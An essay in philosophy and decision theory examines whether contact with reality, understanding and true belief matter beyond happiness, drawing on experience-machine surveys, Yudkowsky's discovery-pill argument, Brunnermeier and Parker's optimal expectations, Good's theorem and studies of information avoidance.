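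Rowland didn't let respondents answer that the choice makes no difference, which is what a hedonist should say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a severe mistake. But Rowland did ask respondents to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. If most had been indifferent, we would also expect them to split about evenly between the two boxes.

*Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) raises a more serious difficulty, which it calls the freebie problem. Suppose a woman is 99% sure that only experience matters, and she can have the same experiences in the machine or in real life. If she is right, she loses nothing by choosing real life, and if she is wrong, she gains something. *Is The Experience Machine Fatal to a Utilitarian Conception of Justice?* (Geist, 2024) expresses this as a calculation. Let x be the value of the experiences,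 y the value that reality would have if it mattered, and p her confidence that only experience matters. The machine is worth x and real life is worth x + (1 − p)y, which is greater unless p is 1. She should therefore choose real life even though she is almost certain that hedonism is true.

This makes Rowland's result weaker evidence than it looks, though most respondents said that reality matters in itself, a reason that goes beyond hedging. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer raise a further doubt about such comparisons. They think we prefer the real life partly because it does some good for other people, which is a moral reason, not a reason about what is good for the person living it.

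Even without these problems, the comparison, like the last test in Plato's dialogue, couldn't show how much contact with reality is worth. The original machine did better on this point, because people had to give up bliss to refuse it.

In a more recent survey at a Chinese university, published in 2021, Inglis asked about a future in which everyone in the world is connected to a machine that produces constant bliss without any virtual reality. Only 5.3% of respondents called this a good future that we should desire to achieve. Such a world has no understanding, which may make the survey seem more relevant to our question than Nozick's thought experiment, but it also has no friendship, art or conversation. Asking about everyone also invites people to judge what would be right for humanity rather than what would be good for one person.

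### Why a percentage is not a rate

In workshop slides, Weijers sums up the fall in refusals from 58% to 32% as showing that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. This confuses the number of people who choose reality with how much each of them values it.

Suppose the machine offers everyone 10 more units of joy than real life, and each person refuses if reality is worth more than 10 units to her. Here are 100 people who would produce Weijers's results:

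| Number of people | Worth of reality with family there | Worth of reality without family |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 5 | 3 |
| 26 | 11 | 9 |
| 32 | 20 | 18 |

When their families are in reality, 58 of them refuse, but only 32 do once their families have gone. Yet reality is worth only 2 units less to each person, so its average worth has fallen by less than a fifth, from 11.36 to 9.36. We could just as easily choose numbers that made it fall by nine tenths.

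For the same reason, we can't infer from an 84% refusal rate that people value reality highly. Perhaps 84 people in 100 would refuse 10 units of joy but accept 12, and the other 16 would accept 9. Everyone would then accept a slightly better machine. Or perhaps 84 people give contact with reality lexical priority over joy, and 16 care only about joy. In that case nobody has an exchange rate, and offering more joy wouldn't change the result. We can't distinguish these two populations by asking each person a single question, especially without specifying how much joy the machine adds.

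A form with only two options also can't distinguish people who don't rank the two lives from those who do. Someone like the woman with a range of rates has to tick one, and Weijers or Rowland would then count her with people who had a firm preference.

We also can't treat a set of surveys as if they described one mind. In Weijers's 2014 study, the students who refused Nozick's machine and the students who recommended it to Boris were different people, so each of them could have had coherent preferences. To find out whether someone trades joy against reality consistently, we have to ask the same person about several trades.

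### How to measure one

Researchers could measure the rate at which a person trades joy for reality by increasing the joy offered in the machine until she chooses it. They could first ask her to keep a diary and count her good days, so that she knows what 15 good days in a month are like. They would then ask whether she would choose a real life with 15 good days a month or a machine life with 16. If she chooses reality, they would offer 17 in the machine, and so on. If she refuses at 23 and accepts at 24, reality is worth between 8 and 9 good days a month to her.

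The researchers would have to repeat this with other starting points, because different ways of valuing joy and contact can lead to the same answer from a single starting point. The table shows how many good days the machine must offer before each of three people will enter it.

| Good days a month in real life | Fixed worth of 9 good days | Real days worth 1.6 times as much | Lexical priority for contact |
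|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | 8 | refuses every offer |
| 10 | 19 | 16 | refuses every offer |
| 15 | 24 | 24 | refuses every offer |

The first two people agree when real life has 15 good days and disagree when it has 5. For the second person, contact and joy are complementary, so contact is worth less when there is little to enjoy.

The last column is harder to interpret. A month has only about 30 days, so a person who would need 40 good days to make up for losing reality will refuse every offer, just as someone who gives contact with reality lexical priority would. Some judges in Mill's test are similar, valuing one pleasure so highly that no amount of the other that fits in a human life could make up for losing it. A question about risk would separate the two kinds of people: would they accept one extra good day every month, in real life, along with a one-in-a-billion chance of ending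 up in the machine? Someone who gives contact lexical priority has to say no, however small the chance, while someone with a very high but finite rate will say yes if the chance is small enough. People reason badly about tiny probabilities, so the researchers should ask this in several ways.

To measure how much the status quo affects answers, researchers could tell half the respondents that they have always lived in reality and the other half that they have always lived in the machine, with the same family and friends available in both cases. If the first group typically needs 24 good days to enter and the second will stay for 18, their starting point is partly determining their answers. A third answer, "I can't rank them", would identify people who have no exact exchange rate. If a respondent gives that answer at 20 good days and still gives it at 21, she didn't regard the two lives as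 equally good.

Smith would object that none of these people would be facing a real tank, and he thinks no survey can reproduce the feelings of someone who is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people may judge what is valuable better when they are calm. That is a good reply if we want to know which life they think is better, but not if we want to predict what they would do.

All this would measure how much people value contact with reality. To find how much joy they would trade for understanding, the researchers should keep contact the same in both lives. They could offer two programs on the same machine, one that taught the actual laws of nature and another that taught invented laws, just as elegant and just as enjoyable to work out. A respondent who would give up three good days a month for the first program wants to understand the actual world, even if she will never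 have contact with it again. If a respondent would give up nothing, the researchers would have to ask her why. She may not care about understanding, or, if she agrees with Chalmers, she may think that the invented laws are true of the world she would be living in.

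## A pill that gives the joy of discovery without the discovery

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls a talk in which the futurist Greg Stock predicted that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Yudkowsky told him after the talk that such pills were probably possible but that he wouldn't voluntarily take them. Stock answered that the pills would be so much better, and so much more fun than doing the work, that real discovery couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take them. Stock seemed surprised by this answer, which Yudkowsky hadn't expected.

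Unlike Nozick's experience machine, the pill would leave people in the real world with their friends, so nobody would have to refuse it to avoid leaving a spouse.

### What the pill leaves out

The pill could give a chemist only the elation of a discovery, or it could also convince her that she had discovered something. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted that elation alone would work, because her mind would search for the accomplishment and find nothing. Another pointed out that drugs and sleep already produce feelings of great discovery, which fade with the drug or leave only an illegible scribble in the morning. If the pill gives only elation, the chemist's beliefs are no less accurate, and she loses only the time she would have spent in the laboratory. If it gives her a false belief, she also misunderstands her own life.

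Either way, she misses more than understanding. A real discovery would add to human knowledge and be her own achievement. A student who works through a famous proof gains understanding but discovers nothing. Yudkowsky cares about achievement separately from understanding. He says he values freedom and would think less of a good outcome if people had not achieved it themselves, even if they never learned that someone else had arranged it. So he should have doubts about a pill that put a correct new proof straight into his head, although someone who only wanted to understand would gladly take it.

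Another commenter imagined a case that separates understanding from achievement. Suppose the true laws of nature are simple, fill a 500-page book, and hold no surprises for anyone over 19. People found this so boring that most of them moved into our world, a simulation with stranger laws, and forgot the real one. Anyone who left the simulation would understand the actual universe completely but have nothing left to discover and much less fun. One reader said he would leave, though partly because he thinks our world contains too much suffering, so we can't tell from his answer how much he would give up to understand.

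### The argument for refusing

Yudkowsky argues against the view that all human desires come down to a desire for happiness, our own or other people's. He grants that people tend to do what makes them happy, but denies that happiness must be their only reason. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post, it reduces his pain, but he may have a more important reason for taking it, such as finishing the post. To reduce all value to happiness, we would have to show that happiness is the only result that counts in any decision, not just that it always counts most.

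He then asks whether a thing can have value apart from anyone's experience of it. He would not value a screensaver that made beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody saw them. Similarly, he thinks a scientific discovery has its full value only if someone takes joy in it. But he thinks the discovery must also be genuine, which makes joy and discovery complementary. In ordinary life they usually come together, so it is hard to tell which we want unless we have to choose between them, as we do with the pill.

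Finally, he considers what a preference can be about. He would be disturbed if people retreated into holodecks (the simulated environments of *Star Trek*) and fell in love with mindless programs, even if they never found out. He wouldn't enter one himself, even if he could take a pill to forget having done so, because his preference is about what happens and forgetting wouldn't change that.

Suppose the chemist gives a utility of 10 to making a real discovery and enjoying it, 4 to enjoying one that she only imagines, and 0 to years of failed research. If her research has an even chance of success, its expected utility is 5 and the pill's is 4, so she refuses the pill. She still refuses if the pill also erases her memory of taking it. She would then believe that she was living in the outcome worth 10, but she chooses beforehand, when she knows that the pill leads to the outcome worth 4.

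However, she would take the pill if her chance of success fell below 40%. She can care about the world beyond her own mind and still accept the joy alone when discovery is unlikely enough.

A commenter compares two futures. In one, a person you love dies. In the other, she lives, but a change to your brain convinces you that she has died. The two would feel the same to you, and most of us would choose the second, so we can have preferences about things we will never experience. Still, a hedonist can explain this choice, because the person who lives will have joys of her own. Stock's pill is a harder test for hedonism if we ignore any good that a real discovery would do for other people, because the discovery would then add no joy beyond what the pill gives.

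### The type error

A hedonist might say that the chemist refuses because the thought of real research pleases her more than the thought of the pill. One commenter had similarly told a classmate that people always choose the option they are happiest anticipating. Yudkowsky answers this kind of reply in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, calling it a "type error".

Programmers sort data into types, such as whole numbers and text, and a strict programming language stops with an error if given one type where it needs another. The utilities of outcomes and the expected utilities of actions are both numbers, but they are different types, as wind speeds and temperatures are. Yudkowsky gives the sister's survival a utility of 1 and her death 0. She has a 90% chance of surviving with penicillin and a 30% chance without it, so giving her the drug has an expected utility of 0.9. But her brother,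 like the mother who saved her son from the truck, is trying to bring about an outcome, which is his sister's survival.

The hedonist first claims that the chemist wants only futures in which she feels good, which implies that she should take the pill. When she refuses, he claims instead that refusing feels better to her while she is choosing. He could say the same of any choice she made, so this doesn't tell us what she is trying to bring about. If she were after pleasant anticipation, she should accept a second pill that made the thought of taking the first one delightful, but presumably she would refuse that too.

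This refutes a bad defence of hedonism, but a careful hedonist makes no type error. He can assign utilities to outcomes based only on how people feel in them. He will then take the pill, and he is as consistent as the chemist who refuses it.

### Ord's reply

The most careful hedonist reply came from a commenter with the account name toby_ord2, apparently the philosopher Toby Ord. He says that he doesn't aim only at his own happiness, and that probably nobody does. But he thinks happiness, broadly understood, is the only thing good for a person. On this view, the chemist could coherently fight to avoid the pill and also think her life would go better if someone slipped it into her drink.

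Ord distinguishes psychological hedonism, the theory that people ultimately aim only at their own happiness, from the theory that only happiness is good for them. People easily confuse such claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* notes that Jeremy Bentham asserted both a psychological and an ethical hedonism in the first two sentences of one book. Dietz (2021), in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, uses "intrinsic value" for what is valuable for its own sake and "intrinsic desire" for what someone wants for its own sake, which is what Yudkowsky's examples show.

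When another reader asked Ord for a case in which the two theories differ, he answered that people who help a lover out of love end up happier than people who do it in order to be happy. A third reader referred to Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a more detailed example. Kate, a writer, cares so much about her books that she works herself into exhaustion and depression. She would be happier if she worked less, but she would work less only if she cared much less about her books, and then her work would bore her, which would be even worse for her. So even if only happiness is good for Kate, she is better off wanting something other than happiness.

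Ord is right that someone can refuse the pill while believing it would be good for her. Parents often give up some of their own good for a child. The chemist's case is stranger, because if her discovery would help nobody, she gives up joy and no one else gains any. A hedonist will call that a waste. Yudkowsky can answer that he wants a future with real science in it, and that he never claimed the discovery would be good for him. He and Ord could therefore agree about what he would choose and even about which choice would be better for him, but they would still disagree about whether he has a good reason to want real science.

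As Ord points out, Yudkowsky asked whether we *should* care about the things that make us happy apart from the happiness they bring, but he answered by showing that he does. A woman who refuses antibiotics to keep her body natural may be consistent too, but most of us think she is making a mistake. We could try to change her mind by showing that "natural" is a muddled category. It is less clear what Yudkowsky could be confused about, since he knows exactly what the pill does.

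Ord also gave three reasons for his own view, which differ in strength. The first is that almost everything we want for ourselves makes us happier, and we usually find we wouldn't want it otherwise. He thinks that if some goods seem to be exceptions, it is because people have trouble imagining them without the happiness. In a dissertation on well-being, Fanciullo defends a related view called reliabilist hedonism, on which our intuitions about what is good for us track what has reliably brought us enjoyment. A chemist has years of evidence that she enjoys finding things out and none about Stock's pill, so her reluctance to take it may only be caution about an untested product. We could check this by asking chemists who had taken the pill for years and knew how well it worked.

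Ord's second reason is that our lives can't go better because of things that don't affect our mental states, such as what someone else does in private. If he is right, a physicist's life goes just as well if the law she believes in is false, provided everything seems the same to her. But understanding could still have some value, because a physicist who has followed a difficult derivation is in a different mental state from one who only feels as though she has. Ord thinks happiness best explains why some mental states make a life better than others, but a pluralist can say that insight is also part of the explanation.

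His third reason is an objection to the view that a life goes well when the person's preferences are satisfied. If he and his wife each want the other's life to go well, that view may count each of them twice. It also counts preferences that rest on mistakes, such as wanting a Ferrari because Ferraris are safer. Both are problems for that view, but not for the view that understanding is good for people whether or not they want it.

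Fanciullo also describes objective hedonism, under which a person would sometimes be better off refusing the pill. According to this view, an enjoyable experience does more for a person's well-being if the thing she enjoys has objective worth. If enjoying a real discovery counts double, for example, the pill is the better choice only if it provides more than twice as much joy. A person could therefore give up some joy to make a real discovery without going against her own interests, although a discovery that nobody enjoyed would still do nothing for anyone's well-being.

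### Wanting to stay

A later commenter shares much of Yudkowsky's concern for freedom but admits that if someone forced him into pure bliss, he might not want to go back. He suspects he values freedom partly because he knows what it is like to be defenceless and in danger, and that he would care far less about having a way out if nothing threatened him. So he asks whether he should trust the values he has now or the ones he would have in paradise.

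His wish to stay would not by itself show that the bliss was better, because a drug that made him love sorting buttons could leave him just as unwilling to stop. His new opinion deserves more weight than his old one if he changed his mind because he learned how good an experience can be. But if the drug only removed his interest in science, he is no better placed to compare the two lives than he was before.

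A fairer trial would let him take the pill for a month, wait until it had worn off, and ask him to choose while he remembered both lives clearly. If he chose the pill then, Yudkowsky would have to take his judgment seriously. Ideally the pill wouldn't be addictive, since a craving could distort his choice. But any mind that could edit its own values would still face Yudkowsky's question about which values to trust.

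### A future full of pills

One reader asked Ord what would follow if the best world were the one with the most happiness. With limited resources, achieving that might mean putting everyone in a vat, or turning the universe into computers that only simulate one person in ultimate happiness, over and over. Yudkowsky discusses such futures in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the people or machines that shape it have inherited human values in detail. He thinks losing any one of several human values would ruin everything.

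Two of his examples are Stock's pill and its opposite. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but doesn't care whether its feelings correspond to anything outside it. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. He also imagines a mind that makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them, though he isn't sure such a mind is possible.

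The first example combines a loss of contact with reality with a loss of novelty. Yudkowsky calls that future dull, boring and repetitive, because the mind only feels that it is meeting new things. But he had already used boredom as a separate example, in which a mind replays one perfect experience for ever. To test contact with reality alone, we should imagine a mind whose false discoveries really do vary, with a new and beautiful theory every morning. That future seems worse than one with real science, but it is much harder to believe that it is worth almost nothing. Eleven days earlier, in *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky had named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's value. He did not include contact with reality.

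In 2007 he had said only that a discovery needs joy to have its *full* value, so joy without discovery could still have some value. The table shows how much depends on whether it does. The last three columns give the scores of three laboratories and a strong version of Stock's pill under three ways of valuing them.

| Option | Joy | Discovery | Joy alone | Sum plus product | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
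| Poor laboratory | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Good laboratory | 4 | 3 | 4 | 19 | 12 |
| Great laboratory | 6 | 5 | 6 | 41 | 30 |
| Pill | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Someone who measures value by the product of joy and discovery will refuse the pill however strong it is, as Yudkowsky said he would. Someone who measures it by their sum plus their product will refuse a pill with 40 units of joy but accept one with 42, even though she values discovery for its own sake and values joy and discovery more together than apart. So Yudkowsky's remark about full value is not enough to support his promise never to take the pills. The promise also requires that joy without discovery be worth nothing, or that its worth have a ceiling.

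The table also illustrates the main argument that value is fragile. All three ways of scoring rank the laboratories in the same order, so someone could safely choose among them by joy alone. But once the pill is available, the option with the most joy involves no discovery. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, calls the general version of this "extremal Goodhart". Two standards may agree about ordinary options but disagree completely about the best option in a much larger range. A very powerful mind, such as an advanced AI system, could search that larger range.

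Carlsmith asks what would follow for human beings if value were fragile in this sense, without trying to settle whether it is. Some of his friends are happy with futures in which people have the best possible experiences inside experience machines, or repeat them endlessly. If they still thought so after careful reflection, Yudkowsky would have to regard them much as he regards an AI that turns the universe into paperclips. Even people who care only about pleasure might disagree slightly about which pleasure was best, and each might then find the others' ideal future nearly worthless. Carlsmith extends this reasoning to a person who trusts only his present self, since even reading a book might change his values a little. Carlsmith stresses that Yudkowsky doesn't hold this view.

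The claim that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough is, according to Carlsmith, a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He also reports Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special kinds of small difference. Deleting a whole value, such as contact with reality, is a much bigger change than giving it slightly less weight. In the table, someone who scored futures by joy plus 0.9 times discovery plus 0.9 times the product would still rank the three laboratories in the usual order and choose the same future as with full weight on all three.

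The claim that losing contact would ruin the future can't be a reason to value contact, because it already assumes a way of scoring futures. A future of pills is worth nothing if we score by the product, but if we score by joy alone, the great laboratory achieves only 6 of a possible 50, and a hedonist could complain that Yudkowsky's future loses 88% of what matters. If contact with reality is as important as Yudkowsky thinks, the argument shows how much we could lose. To find out whether contact is that important, we have to go back to cases like Stock's pill.

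Carlsmith thinks much of the danger comes from imagining a single agent that arranges the whole universe to suit itself. People have never had identical values, and they have lived together partly because nobody had that much power. Suppose the hedonist and someone who scores by the product of joy and understanding each controlled half the resources, and half the resources produced half the score. The hedonist would fill his half with pills, and the other would fill hers with great laboratories. The whole would then be worth 28 out of 50 to him and 15 out of 30 to her. Each would get at least half of what they would have got by controlling everything, and neither would have to accept the other's exchange rate between joy and understanding.

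## Comfortable false beliefs and what accuracy is worth

Greg Stock's pill is hypothetical, but people already get some joy from slightly false beliefs. A singer who has auditioned for an opera chorus will enjoy the weeks of waiting more if she overestimates her chance of getting in, but she may also turn down other work she will later need. In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), the economists Brunnermeier and Parker worked out what a person should believe if both the enjoyment and the worse decisions count.

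### Why some optimism pays

In their model, a person's happiness now depends partly on the pleasures she expects later, weighted by how likely she thinks they are. She is happier now if she overestimates the chance of good outcomes. But she also acts on those beliefs, so she can't enjoy believing that she will be rich tomorrow and still save like someone who might be poor. She also can't believe in the impossible, so she can expect to win a lottery only if she has a ticket.

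Brunnermeier and Parker define the best beliefs as the ones that give her the highest average happiness over her whole life, where the true probabilities determine the average. In their simplest example, she invests some money in one period and spends the proceeds in the next. If we ignore any discount for the future, her well-being is

½ × (expected utility by her own probabilities) + ½ × (expected utility by the true probabilities).

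The first half is the pleasure of looking forward to the money, and the second is what she gets, on average, from spending it. Her beliefs affect the second half only through the investment she makes.

Suppose she starts with the true probabilities and moves a little probability from a bad result to a good one. The first half rises in proportion to the amount she moves. The second half hardly falls, because she was investing the best amount and a small departure from it does little harm, just as a step from the top of a rounded hill loses almost no height. Economists call such a gain first-order and such a loss second-order. If she halves the shift, the gain halves but the loss falls to about a quarter, so a small enough shift will typically leave her better off.

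Some invented numbers for the singer illustrate this. Her true chance is 40%, and her bias, d, is the amount she adds to it, so with a bias of 0.1 she thinks her chance is 50%. The bias gives her 0.2d of extra joy, and the work she wrongly turns down takes away d². The last two columns include a penalty for inaccuracy, explained below.

| Bias d | Extra joy | Cost of worse decisions | Net gain | Net gain with a further penalty of d² | Net gain with a further penalty of 0.2d |
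|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 | 0.005 | −0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.0225 | 0.0075 | −0.015 | −0.0225 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

Without any penalty, the best bias is 0.1. Above that, the harm from her bad decisions grows faster than the joy she gets from optimism, and at 0.2 her net gain is zero.

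The argument shows that some bias is best, but not that the best bias is small. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, a risky asset has a 75% chance of doing well. At the price that balances supply and demand, 78% of investors think the chance is 82% and buy the asset, while the other 22% think it is 38% and bet against it. Both groups look forward to winning, and neither believes the true figure. *A Behavioral Defense of Rational Expectations* has a more extreme case, in which an agent can make a burdensome effort towards a goal that also depends on luck. If nothing else restrains his optimism, his best belief by this standard is that luck alone is certain to achieve the goal. He therefore makes no effort and expects a perfect result, but the average result falls short of that.

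### Adding accuracy as a terminal value

Brunnermeier and Parker mention that their model could include a penalty for beliefs that stray too far from reality. They intend the penalty to represent limits on what people can believe, but it can also represent a person's desire for accurate beliefs for their own sake.

Suppose the singer is such a person, and an error of d carries a further penalty of d² just because it is an error. Her best bias falls from 0.1 to 0.05, so she gives up half of the extra joy but still deceives herself a little. If the further penalty is 0.2d instead, it exactly cancels the joy, leaving only the harm from bad decisions, and her best bias is zero.

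The shape of the penalty matters more here than its weight. If we multiply the d² penalty by 99, so that she cares far more about accuracy than about her decisions, her best bias is still 0.001. Squaring a small error makes it much smaller, so there is always some error small enough that the joy outweighs the penalty. Valuing truth for its own sake therefore rules out self-deception only if the penalty for small errors is large enough to outweigh the joy they bring.

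Standard measures of accuracy don't give small errors enough weight to rule out every comfortable illusion. The Brier score, often used to grade weather forecasts, squares the gap between a forecaster's confidence and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a singer's true chance of success is 40%, her average penalty is 0.24 when she is 40% confident and 0.25 when she is 50% confident. The difference, 0.01, is the square of her 0.1 bias. Other smooth scores that give true probabilities the best average also penalize small biases very little, because the average score barely changes near the true probability. To rule out every comfortable illusion, the singer would have to weigh each error in proportion to its size, and heavily enough to outweigh the joy it brings, or give accuracy lexical priority over joy.

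Each of these attitudes is coherent, and we could find out which one she has by changing how much she enjoys optimism. Penalties of 0.1d and d² both give her a best bias of 0.05. But if optimism became half as enjoyable, so that it brought only 0.1d of joy, she would become perfectly accurate under the first penalty and keep a bias of 0.025 under the second.

### Good's theorem

In 1967, the mathematician I. J. Good published a theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideal decision-maker. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the theorem in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

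Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain the theorem with a bet on the racehorse Red Rum, in which you win or lose a dollar. If you think he has an even chance, the bet is worth nothing to you on average. Suppose you can listen to a free tip first. You think the tipster is as likely to predict a win as a loss, and that Red Rum's chance is 70% if he predicts a win and 30% if he predicts a loss. You will bet only if the tipster predicts a win, when the bet is worth 40 cents on average. You expect that half the time, so listening is worth 20 cents.

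The general proof works because you can always ignore the tip. Choosing the best act for each possible answer can't do worse on average than choosing a single act for all of them. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends the result to people who update on uncertain information.

Good assumes that you maximise expected utility, that you revise your beliefs by the rules of probability, and that listening to the tip doesn't affect the race. He also assumes that the payoff of each act depends only on the act and the state of the world, so what you believe while you wait for the result makes no difference to it. This last assumption fails if anticipation is itself pleasant or unpleasant.

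Suppose a man has an even chance of having inherited a disease. His contentment over the next few years would be 10 if he knew he was healthy, 0 if he knew he was ill, and 8 if he remained unsure. A test would lower his contentment by 3 on average, from 8 to 5. If knowing the result would improve his decisions by 2 units on average, he does better to refuse the test, even if it is free, but he should take it if the improvement would be 4.

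We can describe this in two ways, and neither makes him irrational. Ahmed and Salow point out that "free" in the theorem excludes anything the agent considers a cost. If he counts lost contentment as a cost, the test isn't free and the theorem doesn't apply. If we call the test free anyway, the theorem's payoffs leave out something he cares about.

Enjoying anticipation is not enough to make someone avoid news. If the man's contentment when unsure were 5, halfway between the extremes, the test would leave his contentment unchanged on average. Someone who revises her beliefs properly expects news to leave her confidence unchanged on average, so she has a reason to avoid it only if losing hope would hurt more than certainty would please her. The singer's joy rises in proportion to her confidence, so she wouldn't avoid an early phone call from the opera house. The call would in fact lower her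 joy by 0.02 units on average, because her true chance is 40% and not the 50% she assumes.

Other exceptions to the theorem don't involve feelings. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. By glancing at it, you learn the hand's position only to within one place. If it points at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and you think an even number is more likely because two of those three are even. The same thing happens at every position, so looking always leads you to favour the wrong answer. If you could pay 60 cents for a bet on odd or even that returned a dollar, you would do better not to look. You can't correct for the error, because you can't tell exactly which three positions the glance has left open. Ahmed and Salow admit that philosophers dispute whether evidence works this way.

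*Can free evidence be bad?* argues that the theorem also fails for people whose beliefs or desires are imprecise, at least under the plausible existing decision rules for such people. So the woman with no exact exchange rate between joy and understanding can't always rely on it.

### People who would rather not know

Many people turn down free information. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews the evidence and counts a case as active avoidance only if the person knows the information is available and would avoid it even if it were free.

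In one study, participants could get tested for two herpes viruses. 5% gave up $10 to avoid learning their result for the first virus, and 16% did so for the second, which most of them considered more serious. In another experiment, people took an intelligence test or had others rate their looks. Those who got discouraging early feedback were less likely to want the full results, and some paid not to see them.

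Other figures are less clear. A survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV found that 18% of those who had taken a test never came back for the result. But only 23% of that group, or about 4% of everyone tested, said they were afraid to hear it. The rest may have been busy or forgetful.

People can also avoid a conclusion after they have the information. In a 1967 experiment, smokers and non-smokers listened to speeches through static that they could remove by pressing a button. Smokers worked harder to hear a speech that denied a link between smoking and cancer than one that affirmed it, and non-smokers did the opposite. In a 2014 study, people revised their opinion of their own ability more after good news than after bad. They revised it too little in both cases, which Golman and colleagues think may protect self-esteem without letting it grow harmfully large. That would be roughly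 the compromise in Brunnermeier and Parker's model.

In some cases joy seems to come from attending to a belief rather than acquiring it. Investors were more likely to log in to their accounts several times over a weekend if the market had risen, even though it was closed and the figures couldn't change. They learned nothing new after the first look, so looking again didn't make their beliefs more accurate.

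These studies show that people trade knowledge for peace of mind, but they don't show that people put no value on accuracy. A participant who gives up $10 to avoid a herpes result might have given up $20 if she were less curious. She also doesn't have to believe anything false. If one in six people like her has the virus and she thinks her chance is one in six, her belief is as accurate as it can be without the test. The smoker who lets the static drown out bad news is closer to self-deception.

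Golman and colleagues see nothing inherently irrational in avoiding information that would make you unhappy. They say that the pleasure and pain people get from their beliefs are a legitimate part of their welfare. But avoiding a test can also harm others, since someone who doesn't learn that he has HIV may pass it on.

### Three reasons to want the truth

Golman and colleagues also cite studies in which people pay for information that seems useless to them, which suggests that some people want truth for its own sake. In his 2006 essay *Why Truth?*, Yudkowsky distinguishes three motives for seeking it.

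One motive for seeking truth is curiosity, which leads us to the questions we find most intriguing. A second is practical. Someone who wants chocolate milk wants to know whether the local shop has any, and someone building an aeroplane needs to know some aerodynamics. A practical person gives priority to questions whose answers might change what she does. A third is the moral belief that seeking truth is noble or a duty. A person with this motive is more likely to reproach others for avoiding the truth.

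Yudkowsky is wary of seeking truth as a moral duty, because people can learn bad habits of thought as duties and then, when they get something wrong, protest that they behaved properly. He admires curiosity but thinks that people motivated by it are often careless about checking their answers. For most of history, he says, stories about gods and heroes satisfied curiosity just as well as science does. Practical aims provide a check, since an aeroplane built on false beliefs may crash.

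Someone who would give up good days to learn the actual laws of nature, instead of equally satisfying invented ones, wants more than the feeling of having an answer. One could doubt this about curious people in general, and Wrenn raises a similar doubt. An unanswered question irritates some people, and they can easily mistake the relief of an answer for the value of truth. But people who enjoyed the stories of gods presumably thought they were true, just as a man who bites into a wax apple wanted an apple, even if the wax looked just as good.

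Grimm (2008) agrees that we seem to have a purely intellectual interest in truth as well as a practical one, and quotes the philosopher Carl Hempel on our "sheer intellectual curiosity". Two of Yudkowsky's three motives, curiosity and morality, can each make accuracy a terminal value, while the third, practicality, makes it only an instrumental one.

### Is truth even useful?

Wrenn has also argued, in *True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable* (2010), that the practical motive rests on a mistake. He compares beliefs to hammers. If one brand makes sturdy blue hammers and another makes fragile yellow ones, the blue hammers are better for driving nails, but not because they are blue. He thinks a true belief can likewise be useful without its truth being what makes it useful.

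Wrenn calls a belief "helpful" if acting on it would achieve the goal. Some true beliefs are not helpful. You may correctly believe that aspirin will cure your headache, but if a prankster has filled the aspirin bottle with sugar pills, acting on that belief won't help you. Some false beliefs are also helpful by luck. Because acting on a helpful belief succeeds whether or not the belief is true, Wrenn concludes that helpfulness "screens off" truth from success, as sturdiness screens off colour.

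This argument seems to prove too much, because the same reasoning would show that a hammer's sturdiness has no instrumental value. We could call a hammer "effective" if swinging it would drive the nail. Some sturdy hammers are not effective, since the user may miss, and once we know that a hammer is effective, learning that it is sturdy doesn't further help us predict whether the nail will go in. Wrenn considers the objection that helpfulness is an artificial property, and replies that truth is no more natural, because the relations that connect our beliefs to the world are just as untidy. Even if he is right, the problem remains that "effective" and "helpful" are both defined to include success.

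Wrenn also concedes most of what a practical person needs, namely that many useful beliefs are true, that truth may be a good sign of helpfulness, and that we may benefit from seeking it. The singer who overestimates her chances will still turn down too much work, but if Wrenn is right, we can't blame that on the falsity of her belief as such.

### Trivial truths

If truth is valuable for its own sake, it should be good to know even things that nobody has any use for. One of Wrenn's examples is the number of Smiths in Smithville, Tennessee, divided by the number of Joneses in Jonesboro, Arkansas. Hardly anyone wants to know this number, and we don't think people are missing anything by not knowing it.

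The philosophers Jonathan Kvanvig and Michael Lynch reply that we ignore such truths only because we have limited time and mental capacity. If learning them took no time or effort, it would be better to know them. Wrenn helps make their case by comparing a being that knows everything with one that knows everything except trivia. The first seems closer to a perfect knower.

Wrenn answers that this would give truth the smallest value possible, since it would matter only when nothing else did. He asks what we ought to give up for truth. Someone who wouldn't give up a bite of chocolate cake to save the *Mona Lisa* is making a mistake about value, but someone who refuses a ten-minute headache in exchange for a billion useless truths is not. If each truth had some value in itself, he argues, a billion of them should be worth a headache. He concludes that truth is probably neutral in itself.

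He denies that we can avoid this conclusion by supposing that each further truth adds less value than the one before, because he thinks the intrinsic value of one true belief can't depend on how many others a person has. Drawing on Moore's idea of organic unities, a pluralist could respond that the value might belong to the whole body of beliefs. In that case, a billion unrelated facts could be worth very little, even though their truth matters in a well-connected theory.

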